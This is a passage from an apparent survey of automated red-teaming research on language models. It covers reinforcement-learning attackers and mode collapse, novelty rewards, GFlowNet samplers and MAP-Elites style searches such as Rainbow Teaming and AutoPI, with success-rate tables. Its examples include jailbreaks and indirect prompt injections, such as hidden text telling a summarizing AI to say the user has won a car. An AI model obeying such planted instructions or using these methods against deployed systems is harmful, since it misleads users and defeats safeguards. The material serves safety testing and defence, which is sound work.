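With the weak penalty, 78 per cent of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked, so the attacker learned to repeat the question.

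Perez and colleagues conclude that their generated questions compare well with the crowdworkers'. The questions generated by reinforcement learning with the strong penalty were about as successful and as varied as the crowdworkers'. A much smaller attacker with 7 billion parameters did better than the crowdworkers on both measures using only few-shot examples (13.4 per cent and 0.34). But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the crowdworkers, who wrote their questions as the first lines of long conversations with other, older bots and may have been saving their better attacks for later.

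About 36 per cent of the crowdworkers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 per cent of the large attacker's. Of the 100 phrases most associated with offence in the chatbot's replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. This suggests that the two sources find partly different failures, although some of the difference may reflect Gopher's usual wording.

The zero-shot questions also exposed failures they weren't generated to find. When the researchers searched the same half a million replies for text copied from Gopher's training data, they found 1,709 cases. The questions about invisibility would presumably have been much less useful for this.

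### Why rewarding success causes repetition

Mode collapse is the tendency of a trained attacker to settle on a few successful prompts. It follows from what the training maximises, which is the average reward:

average reward = Σ π(x) × R(x)

Here π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, and R(x) is the reward for it. Suppose three prompts get the target to mention winning a car, with rewards of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. An attacker that uses them equally often averages 0.89. It can reach 0.90 only by dropping the two weaker prompts, though a tester would much rather have all three.

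If all three earned exactly 0.90, the average would be the same however the attacker divided its attempts. Nothing would then require it to collapse or prevent it from doing so. Training only reinforces prompts that the attacker writes, so one that happens to succeed early comes up more often and gets reinforced again. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise identifies the average-reward objective itself as the source of the pressure to collapse.

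The usual defence is the drift penalty that Perez and colleagues used. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best possible distribution under such a penalty:

π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(R(x)/τ) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting model, τ is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The paper argues that this prevents mode collapse because every prompt that the starting model could write keeps some probability. Each prompt does keep some probability, but it can be very small.

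Suppose that one in 1,000 of the starting model's questions is about invisibility and earns 0.9, while all the others earn 0.04. The formula gives questions about invisibility a 7 per cent share when τ is 0.2 and an 84 per cent share when τ is 0.1. Halving the penalty therefore moves the attacker from asking mostly harmless questions to asking mostly the same question. In the Gopher results, Self-BLEU similarly jumped from 0.52 to 0.79 after a small cut in the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* seems more accurate in saying that the penalty merely opposes collapse and needs careful tuning.

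Training the target along with the attacker, as some systems do, may only delay the narrowing of attacks. An overused trick should stop working once the target learns to resist it, but *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that runs with and without target updates had converged by the 24th iteration.

### Rewarding novelty

Instead of holding the attacker near its starting point, a developer can pay it to go somewhere new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed this idea from research on game-playing programs and robots, which can earn a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their attacker maximises the average of

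R(y) − β log[π(x)/π₀(x)] − λ log π(x) + B_words(x) + B_meaning(x)

The success reward, R(y), is the judge's probability that the target's reply y is toxic. Maximizing this reward alone leads to mode collapse.

The next term, a KL penalty with weight β, is mainly there to keep the prompts close to natural language. Hong and colleagues set β at only 0.001 and add a separate penalty for gibberish when the target is a chatbot.

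The term −λ log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for writing prompts it was unlikely to write. The KL penalty already contains a similar bonus, because log[π(x)/π₀(x)] equals log π(x) − log π₀(x), but the penalty also pulls the attacker towards what the starting model would write. The entropy bonus doesn't, which matters if the starting model is bad at red teaming.

An attacker could score fairly well on all of these terms by choosing at random among fifty old prompts, because none of the terms depends on what the attacker wrote before. The two novelty rewards compare each new prompt with the earlier prompts in the training run. B_words is minus the new prompt's Self-BLEU against all of those prompts, so it penalises shared word sequences. B_meaning is minus the average similarity between the new prompt's embedding and theirs. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model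 assigns to a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both rewards have a weight of 1, the same as the success term.

Suppose the goal is again to get the claim that the reader has won a car into a summary. The attacker has already used a competition notice many times. It now writes that notice again, then a letter from a reader that works slightly less well, then an unrelated sentence about tomatoes. With invented numbers, the attacker has a one in ten chance of writing the notice and a one in a million chance of writing each of the others.

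| Term | Old notice | New letter | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| KL penalty | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Overlap in wording | −0.90 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Similarity in meaning | −0.80 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| Total | −0.75 | 0.23 | −0.17 |

The new letter scores highest overall despite its lower success score. If the attacker keeps writing it, the letter will lose its novelty too, and another prompt will score higher. However, the sentence about tomatoes also scores higher than the old notice, although it fails as an attack. If the attacker can't find new prompts that work, training with these weights will teach it to write new prompts that don't. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning and that the best values may depend on the model and the task.

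The attacker in the experiments was GPT-2, a very small model with 137 million parameters. When the target continued film reviews, the curiosity-driven attacker succeeded about as often as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were much more varied. When the targets were two models trained to follow instructions, its prompts were more varied and also succeeded more often, probably because exploring helped it find prompts that worked.

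The researchers also tested simpler remedies. Raising the KL penalty made the prompts more varied but less successful, and no setting matched the curious attacker on both variety and success. Sampling more randomly helped, but not nearly enough. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording. The novelty rewards increased both kinds of variety, which supports the idea that the attacker needs a record of what it has already tried.

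The paper's most striking result is weaker than it looks. The attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies from Llama 2 that the judge classified as toxic, although Llama 2's developers had reported no toxic replies on a standard test. But some of the replies shown in the paper are strange and plainly not toxic. In one, which the judge gave a 94 per cent chance of being toxic, Llama 2 politely tells the user that they can't become a doctor because they are a language model. In another, it denies that college football is a real activity.

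Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people, including themselves, to attack Llama 2 for five minutes each. None of the 100 attempts got a toxicity score above 0.5, which the paper presents as evidence that automated red teaming is effective. But the program was trained to get high scores and had tens of thousands of attempts, while the people were trying to get toxic replies.

### Making success a threshold

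*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of this objective but turns the success score into a constraint. It maximises the entropy and novelty terms while requiring the average score to stay above a chosen threshold, such as 0.7. It doesn't maximise the score because a tester has little reason to prefer a reply that scores 0.96 for harm to one that scores 0.83, especially since the judge is imperfect.

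The program enforces this with a weight that changes during training. While the average is below the threshold, the weight on success grows until it changes what the attacker writes. Once the average is above the threshold, the weight shrinks, and variety counts for more in the attacker's training. This avoids the problem with the tomatoes, because a run of useless prompts raises the weight on success. Zhao and colleagues handle gibberish the same way, by setting a limit on it.

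DiveR-CT also changes how the program measures novelty in meaning, by comparing each prompt with only the 16 most similar earlier ones. An average over all earlier prompts barely moves once there are thousands of them, so an attacker can find one unusual prompt and keep repeating it. Suppose a prompt has a similarity of 0.1 to each of 10,000 earlier ones. After 16 exact repeats, its average similarity to the whole history is still only 0.101, but its average similarity to the 16 closest prompts is 1, so it no longer counts as novel.

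The main test targeted a small version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the curious attacker's success weight to compare methods at similar success rates. Higher numbers in the two right-hand columns mean more variety.

| Attacker | Success (%) | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
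| Curiosity, standard weight | 86.8 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold of 0.9 | 86.9 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity, lower weight | 69.2 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold of 0.7 | 68.6 | 0.83 | 0.39 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from adding any reward for novelty. DiveR-CT further increases variety in wording, by a good deal at the higher success rate and by less at the lower one. Its lead in variety of meaning is about as large as the differences between training runs, although the Vendi score, another measure of variety in meaning, shows a clearer gain.

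The threshold seems to matter more than the new way of measuring novelty in meaning. When Zhao and colleagues kept the threshold but went back to comparing each prompt with the whole history, variety in meaning rose to 0.41 and variety in wording fell to 0.79. However, that version was trained to maximise something very close to the table's measure of variety in meaning, which gave it an advantage on that measure.

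Perhaps the more practical benefit is control over the success rate. With its standard weights, the curiosity-driven attacker succeeded far less often against the tougher Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. DiveR-CT kept a higher success rate there while producing more varied prompts. Its success rate also fell less when the researchers rescored the replies with a different judge, which suggests that an attacker exploits its judge's quirks less when it isn't trained to maximize the judge's score.

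### Varied goals first, then varied tactics

Curiosity-driven training and DiveR-CT both have the attacker look for any reply that one general judge flags. Beutel and colleagues instead start with a long list of machine-written goals, each with its own criterion for the judge, so reinforcement learning only has to teach the attacker to achieve whichever goal it is given.

The researchers got goals for jailbreaks by having a model turn thousands of harmful requests from an Anthropic dataset into pairs of goals and criteria. Most of the original requests no longer worked, but that didn't matter because they were needed only for variety.

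Each goal also comes with a crude example attack, such as a plain instruction telling any AI that reads the page to say the user has won a car. The attacker receives a higher reward if its first attempt is fairly close in meaning to the example. Because the examples differ, this helps keep the attacks varied.

Even so, the attacker could use one tactic for every goal. It might hide both the car and a recommendation to exercise in a garden-club quiz. Beutel and colleagues therefore have it make several attempts at the same goal in a row. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked, and from the second attempt onwards it earns a reward for being different:

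diversity reward = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt

An attacker could earn this reward by changing the subject instead of the tactic, so the researchers remove the subject from the comparison. They find the directions spanned by the embeddings of all the goals in a batch, subtract the part of each attack's embedding that lies in those directions, and treat the remainder as the attack's style. Two quizzes about different subjects should then count as similar, and a quiz and a letter about the same car should count as different.

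The program multiplies the rewards for success, similarity to the example, diversity and brevity, leaving out any that don't apply to the current attempt. A prompt with a success score of zero therefore gets a total of zero, whereas Hong and colleagues add their rewards, so a useless prompt can still score well if it is new. The program rewards brevity because the attacker would otherwise learn to make its prompts look different by adding irrelevant text.

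The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. Beutel and colleagues trained each attacker three times and tested it with ten attempts per goal. They couldn't train the attackers in the second and third rows for prompt injection, because those attackers need one judge for all goals and what counts as a failure depends on the user's request. For example, mentioning a car is a failure if the user asked about roses but fine if they asked about cars.

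| Attacker | Injection success (%) | Injection style variety | Jailbreak success (%) | Jailbreak style variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, untrained | 2 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Trained on success alone | n/a | n/a | 96 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | n/a | n/a | 69 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, one attempt | 32 | 0.56 | 89 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, several attempts | 42 | 0.50 | 86 | 0.38 |
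| Several attempts, rewarded for new styles | 35 | 0.62 | 79 | 0.48 |

For jailbreaks, the full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of training on success alone, but its attacks were far more varied in style. The curious attacker did worse on both measures, though its success rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 42 points. Beutel and colleagues also found that the curious attacker's prompts looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their measured variety.

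However, these jailbreak attackers mostly didn't pursue the goals they were given. Half of the success reward came from the goal's own criterion and half from a general classifier of unsafe content. The success rates in the table use only the classifier. By the goals' own criteria, the attacker that made one attempt succeeded 15 per cent of the time, and the two that made several succeeded only 3 per cent. An attacker that was supposed to get advice on money laundering usually got some other forbidden content, because that was easier.

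The injection results are therefore better evidence for the method. There, the goal's own criterion was the only measure of success, so an attacker couldn't succeed by doing something else. The researchers also trained the attackers on web pages and tested them on the output of software tools, so the attackers were less likely to have memorised what worked. Success rose from 2 per cent to between 32 and 42 per cent. The reward for new styles made less difference, as its gain over a single attempt (0.62 against 0.56) was well within the variation between runs.

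### Sampling in proportion to reward

All of these attackers are trained to maximise some objective, which makes them repeat themselves, so most need extra terms to offset the repetition. An attacker can instead be trained to write each prompt with a probability proportional to that prompt's reward. If only four prompts were possible, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the attacker would write them 36, 36, 24 and 4 per cent of the time. It would therefore have to keep using the third prompt as well as the two best.

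Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to sample this way. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) applied them to red teaming. The attacker should end up with π(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the total reward of all possible prompts, so training reduces the loss

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible prompt, so the program has to estimate Z as it trains, and a bad estimate can cause the collapse that the method is supposed to prevent. In the example with four prompts, Z is 2.5. If the program estimates it as 1, the loss will push a prompt with a reward of 0.9 towards a probability of 90 per cent instead of 36, leaving little for the other three.

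Training is also sensitive to how sharply the rewards peak. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* addresses this with a second stage, which collects the high-reward prompts that the GFlowNet found and trains the original model to imitate them.

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, which appeared in May 2026, remove Z from the calculation. Their loss compares two prompts at a time:

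(log[π(x₁)/π(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])²

If one prompt has a reward of 0.8 and another has a reward of 0.4, the attacker should write the first twice as often as the second. If it currently writes the first eight times as often, training makes the first less likely and the second more likely, regardless of the value of Z. Kwon and colleagues prove that an attacker with zero loss on every pair samples prompts exactly in proportion to their reward.

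The same prompt can get a different reply and a different score each time, so the program ignores pairs of prompts whose rewards are nearly equal. If the attacker overuses one of two equally good prompts, the program therefore can't correct the imbalance by comparing them directly and has to compare both with weaker prompts instead.

The other fix deals with gibberish, which judges sometimes give middling scores. The program looks at the least predictable words in each prompt and sets the reward to zero if they are too improbable on average. Unlike a KL penalty, this rule doesn't otherwise favour prompts that the original model would have written.

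Kwon and colleagues generated 1,024 prompts with each attacker and counted the distinct successful attacks by grouping those with similar embeddings. The attacker and target were both versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Attacker | Success (%) | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.7 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with curiosity | 36.8 | 4 |
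| GFlowNet | 93.8 | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6 | 134 |

The first row is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which more than 900 successful prompts amount to three distinct attacks. Stable-GFlowNet had about as many successful prompts but averaged seven per distinct attack.

Much of the gain comes from the gibberish rule. In a separate test of the components, an ordinary GFlowNet with a KL-style penalty found 14 distinct attacks, and switching to the pairwise loss raised this only to 20. Replacing the penalty with the gibberish rule gave 67 attacks with the old loss and 108 with the pairwise loss. Ignoring near-ties as well raised the count to 121. The pairwise loss therefore helps mainly when the attacker is free to move away from the original model.

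The prompts succeeded much less often against models that the attacker hadn't trained on, at about 15 per cent for both Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. These are all small models, and it isn't clear how well the method would work against a frontier model that refuses nearly everything, because sampling in proportion to reward provides little guidance when almost every reward is close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues raise a related objection to the 2024 GFlowNet attacker. Its training began with 3,003 harmful prompts that people had collected, and nothing in its objective encourages new kinds of attack. The objection seems to apply to Stable-GFlowNet too, since it also begins by training on existing harmful prompts. Novelty rewards do encourage new kinds of attack, but the curious attacker's four distinct attacks show that these rewards may not be enough.

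Proportional sampling is also possible without a GFlowNet. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* keeps ordinary reinforcement learning but divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. The more likely an attacker model became to write a particular prompt, the smaller its reward for that prompt would be.

### Goals missing from the training

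A trained attacker would be more useful if a developer could describe a new kind of failure and immediately get attacks for it. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested this at NVIDIA in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They took their attack goals from garak, an open-source tool that checks language models for known vulnerabilities.

The attacker, Qwen3-8B, trained on 15 goals. Most involved eliciting offensive speech, such as insults and threats, and a few involved other content, such as product keys for Windows 10. The researchers held back six goals, all related to code or computer terminals, including getting the target to write malware and to recommend software packages that don't exist.

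For each goal, a much larger model wrote 100 specific examples, 20 ways to disguise a request, and five yes-or-no questions for the judge. Combining the examples with the disguises gave the attacker over 36,000 different training instructions. The attacker's reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for output the program couldn't read.

The attacker's success rate rose from 34 to 85 per cent on the goals it had trained on, and from 21 to 29 per cent on the six new goals. An attacker trained against a different target reached 38 per cent on the new goals, but it had done less well in the validation tests used to pick the best model. A developer following the same procedure would therefore have chosen the attacker that reached 29 per cent.

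Some of what the attacker learns carries over to new goals, but most of the improvement doesn't. For some new goals, success peaked early in training and then fell, probably because the attacker was overfitting to the 15 goals it was trained on. The larger model wrote examples and disguises for the new goals too, so the test shows that training made the attacker better at using a suggested disguise for an unfamiliar goal, which is easier than inventing one.

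The success rates for new goals are also rough, because the garak detectors that measure them have faults. The attacker never trained against these detectors, so the rates are less likely to reflect an attacker that has only learned to score well with the judge used in its training. But the malware detector checks only whether the reply contains code, and it misses some programming languages. For some goals, neither the trained nor the untrained attacker ever succeeded, because the larger model's instructions no longer matched what the detector checks for.

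Successful prompts from the trained attackers were slightly less varied on average than those from the untrained model, although the more successful trained attackers tended to be more varied. The mixture of goals, examples and disguises seems to have prevented the worst repetition. In earlier experiments with a single goal, the attacker sometimes learned to copy an example from its instructions, or to ask vaguely for "a script for security purposes", which was enough for the malware detector to count the attack as successful.

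Padmakumar and colleagues also tried adding a reward for prompts that differed from a set of attacks the untrained model had written. In one setup, this made the successful attacks more varied and raised success on the new goals, but slightly lowered it on the old ones. When they added the same reward to their best setup, however, training collapsed, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the goals it had trained on. They suspect that more tuning might have fixed this but didn't have enough computing power to find out.

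## How do methods with a map of attack types search for variety?

A developer can list the kinds of attack in advance and search for a good prompt of each kind, whereas a novelty reward credits an attacker for any prompt unlike its earlier ones, whatever kind of attack it is. The list works as a map, and its gaps are the kinds of attack for which the search hasn't yet found a good prompt.

### Quality-diversity search

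Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ along chosen features. It needs a fitness function f(x), which measures how good a solution x is, and a feature descriptor d(x), which gives the solution's position on the map. If x is a design for a robot, for example, f(x) might be its speed and d(x) its height and weight. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, describe the usual approach, which divides the map into cells and tries to maximise the total of the best fitness in each cell:

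QD score = Σ (over all cells c) max { f(x) : d(x) is in c }

These best solutions make up the archive. An empty cell adds nothing to the score, so the search can raise the score by filling an empty cell or by finding a better solution for a filled one.

The best-known algorithm for this is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It works as follows.

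1. The program generates some random solutions and puts each one in the cell that matches its features.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the solution there.
3. It measures the copy's fitness and features. The features determine which cell the copy belongs to.
4. If that cell is empty, or if the copy is fitter than the current occupant, the program stores the copy there. Otherwise it discards the copy.
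5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of time or has filled enough of the map.

In the earlier example of the web page about roses, the attacker controls one paragraph. A map for this attack could have two features, each with two values. The first feature is the goal, which is for the summary to tell the user either that they have won a car or that they should exercise more. The second is the paragraph's format, either a letter or a quiz. Fitness is the judge's score, and the scores here are invented.

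In the first iteration, the program picks the letter about the car and turns it into a quiz. The quiz scores only 0.2, but its cell is empty, so the program stores it. In the second iteration, the program picks this quiz and changes the prize question into one whose answer is to exercise more. The result scores 0.5 and replaces an exercise quiz that scored 0.3.

| Cell | At the start | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 |
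|---|---|---|---|
| Car, letter | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Car, quiz | empty | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Exercise, letter | empty | empty | empty |
| Exercise, quiz | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| QD score | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

MAP-Elites kept the car quiz, which led to a better prompt in another cell. A search for the single best prompt would have discarded the quiz, because it was much worse than the letter it came from. Researchers call solutions like the quiz stepping stones.

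Mouret and Clune found stepping stones in an experiment with small neural networks. When they traced the ancestors of a few good solutions, the lines often passed through distant parts of the map. MAP-Elites also found a better single solution than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that searched only for the best one. However, they describe the paper as a preliminary draft and meant to redo its experiments. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018) suggests why stepping stones might work. The best solutions in different cells tend to have a lot in common, so a good solution for one cell is a promising starting point for finding another. It also notes that MAP-Elites needs a great many evaluations.

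A cell can stay empty because no solution has those features or because the search didn't find one, and the archive alone doesn't show which.

Mouret and Clune also point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if an engineer can directly produce a design for any chosen cell, because they could then go through the cells one at a time. Robot designers usually can't do this, since they have to build or simulate a robot to find out its weight and energy use. Prompts are much closer to the first case, since anyone can ask a language model for a quiz about winning a car. It is therefore not obvious that red teaming needs an archive of old prompts.

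### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. Its map combines ten categories of risk, such as fraud and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as slang and role play, to make 100 cells. Each iteration has five steps.

1. The program picks a parent prompt at random from the archive. It also picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts score badly.
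2. A language model called the mutator rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the destination's risk category and once to fit its attack style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if it shares too many word sequences with its parent.
4. The target replies to the new prompt. A judge model compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in the destination cell, and decides which is more harmful.
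5. The prompt behind the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

MAP-Elites changes a solution and then determines which cell of the map it belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before rewriting the prompt. This removes the need for a classifier to sort the prompts, keeps the mutator from neglecting categories it would otherwise rarely produce, and directs effort to the weakest cells. However, nothing in the loop checks whether the new prompt belongs in its cell. If the mutator is told to write a prompt in slang, the result goes into the slang column even if it contains none.

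The judge compares replies in pairs because a numerical score has a maximum. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version that replaced a prompt whenever Llama Guard, a safety classifier, gave the new reply a higher probability of being unsafe. The probabilities soon approached 1, and the archive almost stopped changing. This version's success rate was higher according to Llama Guard but lower according to GPT-4, so the search was probably exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. With pairwise comparisons, the archive kept changing even after it was full of successful prompts.

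After 2,000 iterations, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the archive got unsafe replies from the smallest Llama 2 chat model and from Llama 3 8B. The figure was 98 per cent for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates use GPT-4's labels, which matched human labels about as often as human labels matched each other. Instructing Llama 2 to put safety first reduced its rate to 51 per cent, but the model's developers had dropped this instruction because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

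The 92 per cent covers only the prompts that the search kept. Each iteration handled a batch of at least 16 prompts, so the program generated at least 32,000 candidates to fill 100 cells. The search found a working prompt for about 92 of those cells, so the figure is closer to a measure of coverage than to the chance that any one attack succeeds.

Filling the grid also doesn't guarantee that the prompts differ much. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter in step 3, the success rate rose to 99 per cent, but the prompts became more alike, with Self-BLEU rising from 0.42 to 0.79. The categories overlap, so one strong prompt could spread to many cells with small changes. Much of the archive's variety in wording therefore comes from the filter, which discarded about 24 per cent of the rewritten prompts.

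#### Do old prompts help?

Samvelyan and colleagues compared their method with two simpler versions to test whether old prompts are useful stepping stones to new ones. One version wrote each prompt from scratch for its cell, without using the archive. The other rewrote old prompts but never moved them to a different cell. The full method had a higher success rate against Llama 2 than either version, which suggests that reusing old prompts and moving them to other cells both help.

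An experiment with trivia questions gives a better idea of the size of the effect. The program looked for questions that a small Llama 2 model answered worse than a large one, and mapped them by topic, question word and length.

| Version | Average fitness | Cells filled (%) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.91 | 97 | 0.50 |
| Questions written from scratch | 0.79 | 90 | 0.60 |

The archive improved all three measures, but asking directly for each kind of question filled 90 per cent of the map without it. Most of the cells left empty were for short questions. For language models, stepping stones therefore seem to be a useful addition rather than the main reason the method works.

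#### Comparison with PAIR

Rainbow Teaming normally looks for any harmful reply in a category. To compare it with PAIR, which works on one specific request at a time, Samvelyan and colleagues used 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a standard set. Rainbow Teaming generated 1,000 prompts, and PAIR generated 2,000 using the same language model. A prompt counted as successful if any of four replies to it was harmful.

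| Measure | PAIR | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts, according to Llama Guard | 14 | 66 |
| Requests they covered | 11 | 41 |
| Successful prompts, according to JailbreakBench's classifier | 1 | 8 |
| Requests they covered | 1 | 7 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Rainbow Teaming did better on every measure, with half as many prompts. But the number of requests it covered depends heavily on the classifier, with 7 covered according to JailbreakBench's classifier and 41 according to another. In an earlier test with a different attacker model, PAIR covered 4 requests according to JailbreakBench's classifier, so Rainbow Teaming's lead on that measure may be only three requests.

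#### Training on the archive

Samvelyan and colleagues also ran the search 15 times against Llama 2, which produced 15 archives containing 1,500 prompts in total. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the archives and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The success rate of those 300 prompts fell from 92 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and PAIR no longer succeeded on any JailbreakBench request. The model's scores on tests of maths and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

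The test archives came from the same search and covered the same 100 cells, so the first result shows mainly that the model had learned to resist attacks like those in its training. A new search against the improved model was a harder test. It still found new prompts that worked, but they made up 39 per cent of the final archive, down from 92 per cent. According to Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), Meta has also used the method on a commercial scale to help evaluate and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models.

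Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The features and categories are fixed before the search begins, and the size of the grid limits how many prompts the archive can hold. The method also needs a lot of computation. Each iteration makes two batched calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, for a total of 14,000 over a run. A run typically took about two days on a large cluster of graphics processors.

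### Several prompts per cell

An archive with one prompt per cell discards every successful prompt except the cell's best. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold many prompts. It writes many variants of a parent prompt for the destination cell, drops those that are too similar, and adds every remaining variant that scores above 0.6 to the cell.

This requires a return to numerical scores. Comparing 20 new prompts with 50 old ones in pairs could take 1,000 comparisons, whereas scoring the new ones takes 20 calls to the judge. RainbowPlus uses the probability that a small version of Llama Guard assigns to the reply being unsafe. Rainbow Teaming's search came to exploit this kind of score, although small gains in score matter less when the threshold is fixed.

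Dang and colleagues ran both methods for 1,000 iterations with six sets of starting prompts. The table shows their success rates averaged over the six sets.

| Target | Rainbow Teaming (%) | RainbowPlus, all prompts (%) | RainbowPlus, best prompt per cell (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 71 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 77 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30 | 82 | 92 |
| Ministral 8B | 59 | 88 | 96 |

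RainbowPlus's improvement over Rainbow Teaming is probably smaller than it looks. In this re-run, Rainbow Teaming reached 41 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, while Samvelyan and colleagues got about 92 per cent on the similar Llama 3 8B, using twice as many iterations and a much larger mutator. Equal numbers of iterations also don't mean equal running time. On Gemma, RainbowPlus averaged 8.4 hours and Rainbow Teaming 1.2, although RainbowPlus was faster on Llama and Qwen. The judge that guided RainbowPlus and the one that counted its successes were both versions of Llama Guard, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

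RainbowPlus also collected far more prompts (for Ministral, 10,418 compared with 100). Dang and colleagues report that the two methods produced about equally varied wording, but they measured this on only one prompt per cell because Self-BLEU takes too long to calculate for thousands of texts. The other 10,000 or so prompts could therefore be much more repetitive than the ones they measured.

On the HarmBench requests, RainbowPlus succeeded 81.1 per cent of the time on average across 12 targets, compared with 77.2 per cent for AutoDAN-Turbo. Ten of the targets were small open models from 2023 or early 2024. On GPT-4.1 Nano, the newest target, RainbowPlus succeeded on 6 per cent of requests and AutoDAN-Turbo on 20.5 per cent. Dang and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo benefits from building its library of strategies beforehand, while RainbowPlus started without one.

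Others have extended the approach in different directions. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, aim to produce a varied set of attackers.

### Evolving strategies instead of wording

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, June 2026) applied MAP-Elites to short descriptions of attacks. Each description specifies a main strategy, an optional second one, a way of encoding the text and a character for the model to play. Templates turn the description into a prompt, so the program can change the strategy or the encoding without producing nonsense. A developer can also see from the description what each successful attack did.

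The map has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled 36 of them, about 17 per cent, and stopped finding new ones after roughly 20 generations. Some of the empty cells may be impossible to fill, because every prompt contained the same placeholder request in a fixed template, so its length depended mostly on the strategy and encoding.

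A filled cell also isn't necessarily a successful attack, because the archive stores the best prompt for each cell even if the target refused it. No prompt in any cell got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply. Nearly every strategy got the same middling score for an ambiguous reply, so the search had no basis for selecting prompts that were closer to working.

The experiment is best read as a demonstration. A population of 30 over 30 generations allows only about 900 prompts per target, and the targets, which included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were old. The judge looked for refusal phrases, and Mitra estimates from a sample of 50 replies that it was wrong about 12 per cent of the time. With so few prompts and such a crude judge, apparent differences between the models' weaknesses could easily be noise.

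### A map of injection techniques

*AutoPI* (November 2026) replaces the evolving archive with a checklist. Its map is PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts indirect prompt injections by how the attacker constructs the text. The version it uses has six broad classes, such as disguising where the text came from or giving the model a reason to comply. These divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

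For each scenario, the program can first try a known attack. It then asks a language model to write one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques, based on a definition and usually an example. If none of these works, it rewrites each failed injection up to three times, using a judge's diagnosis of what went wrong. The program stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts. This is close to what Mouret and Clune recommend when one can produce a solution for any cell directly.

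The main test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent handles jobs such as banking and travel bookings, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. It compared AutoPI with other attackers, including CtH, which is trained by reinforcement learning, and PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies. The success rates below compare the attackers at roughly equal compute. The coverage figures come from runs in which the other attackers had more attempts than in the equal-compute comparison.

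| Attacker | Scenarios broken (%) | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| CtH | 84.1 | 21 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the known attack only | 68.2 | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3 | 22 |
| AutoPI, going through the taxonomy | 42.9 | 31 |

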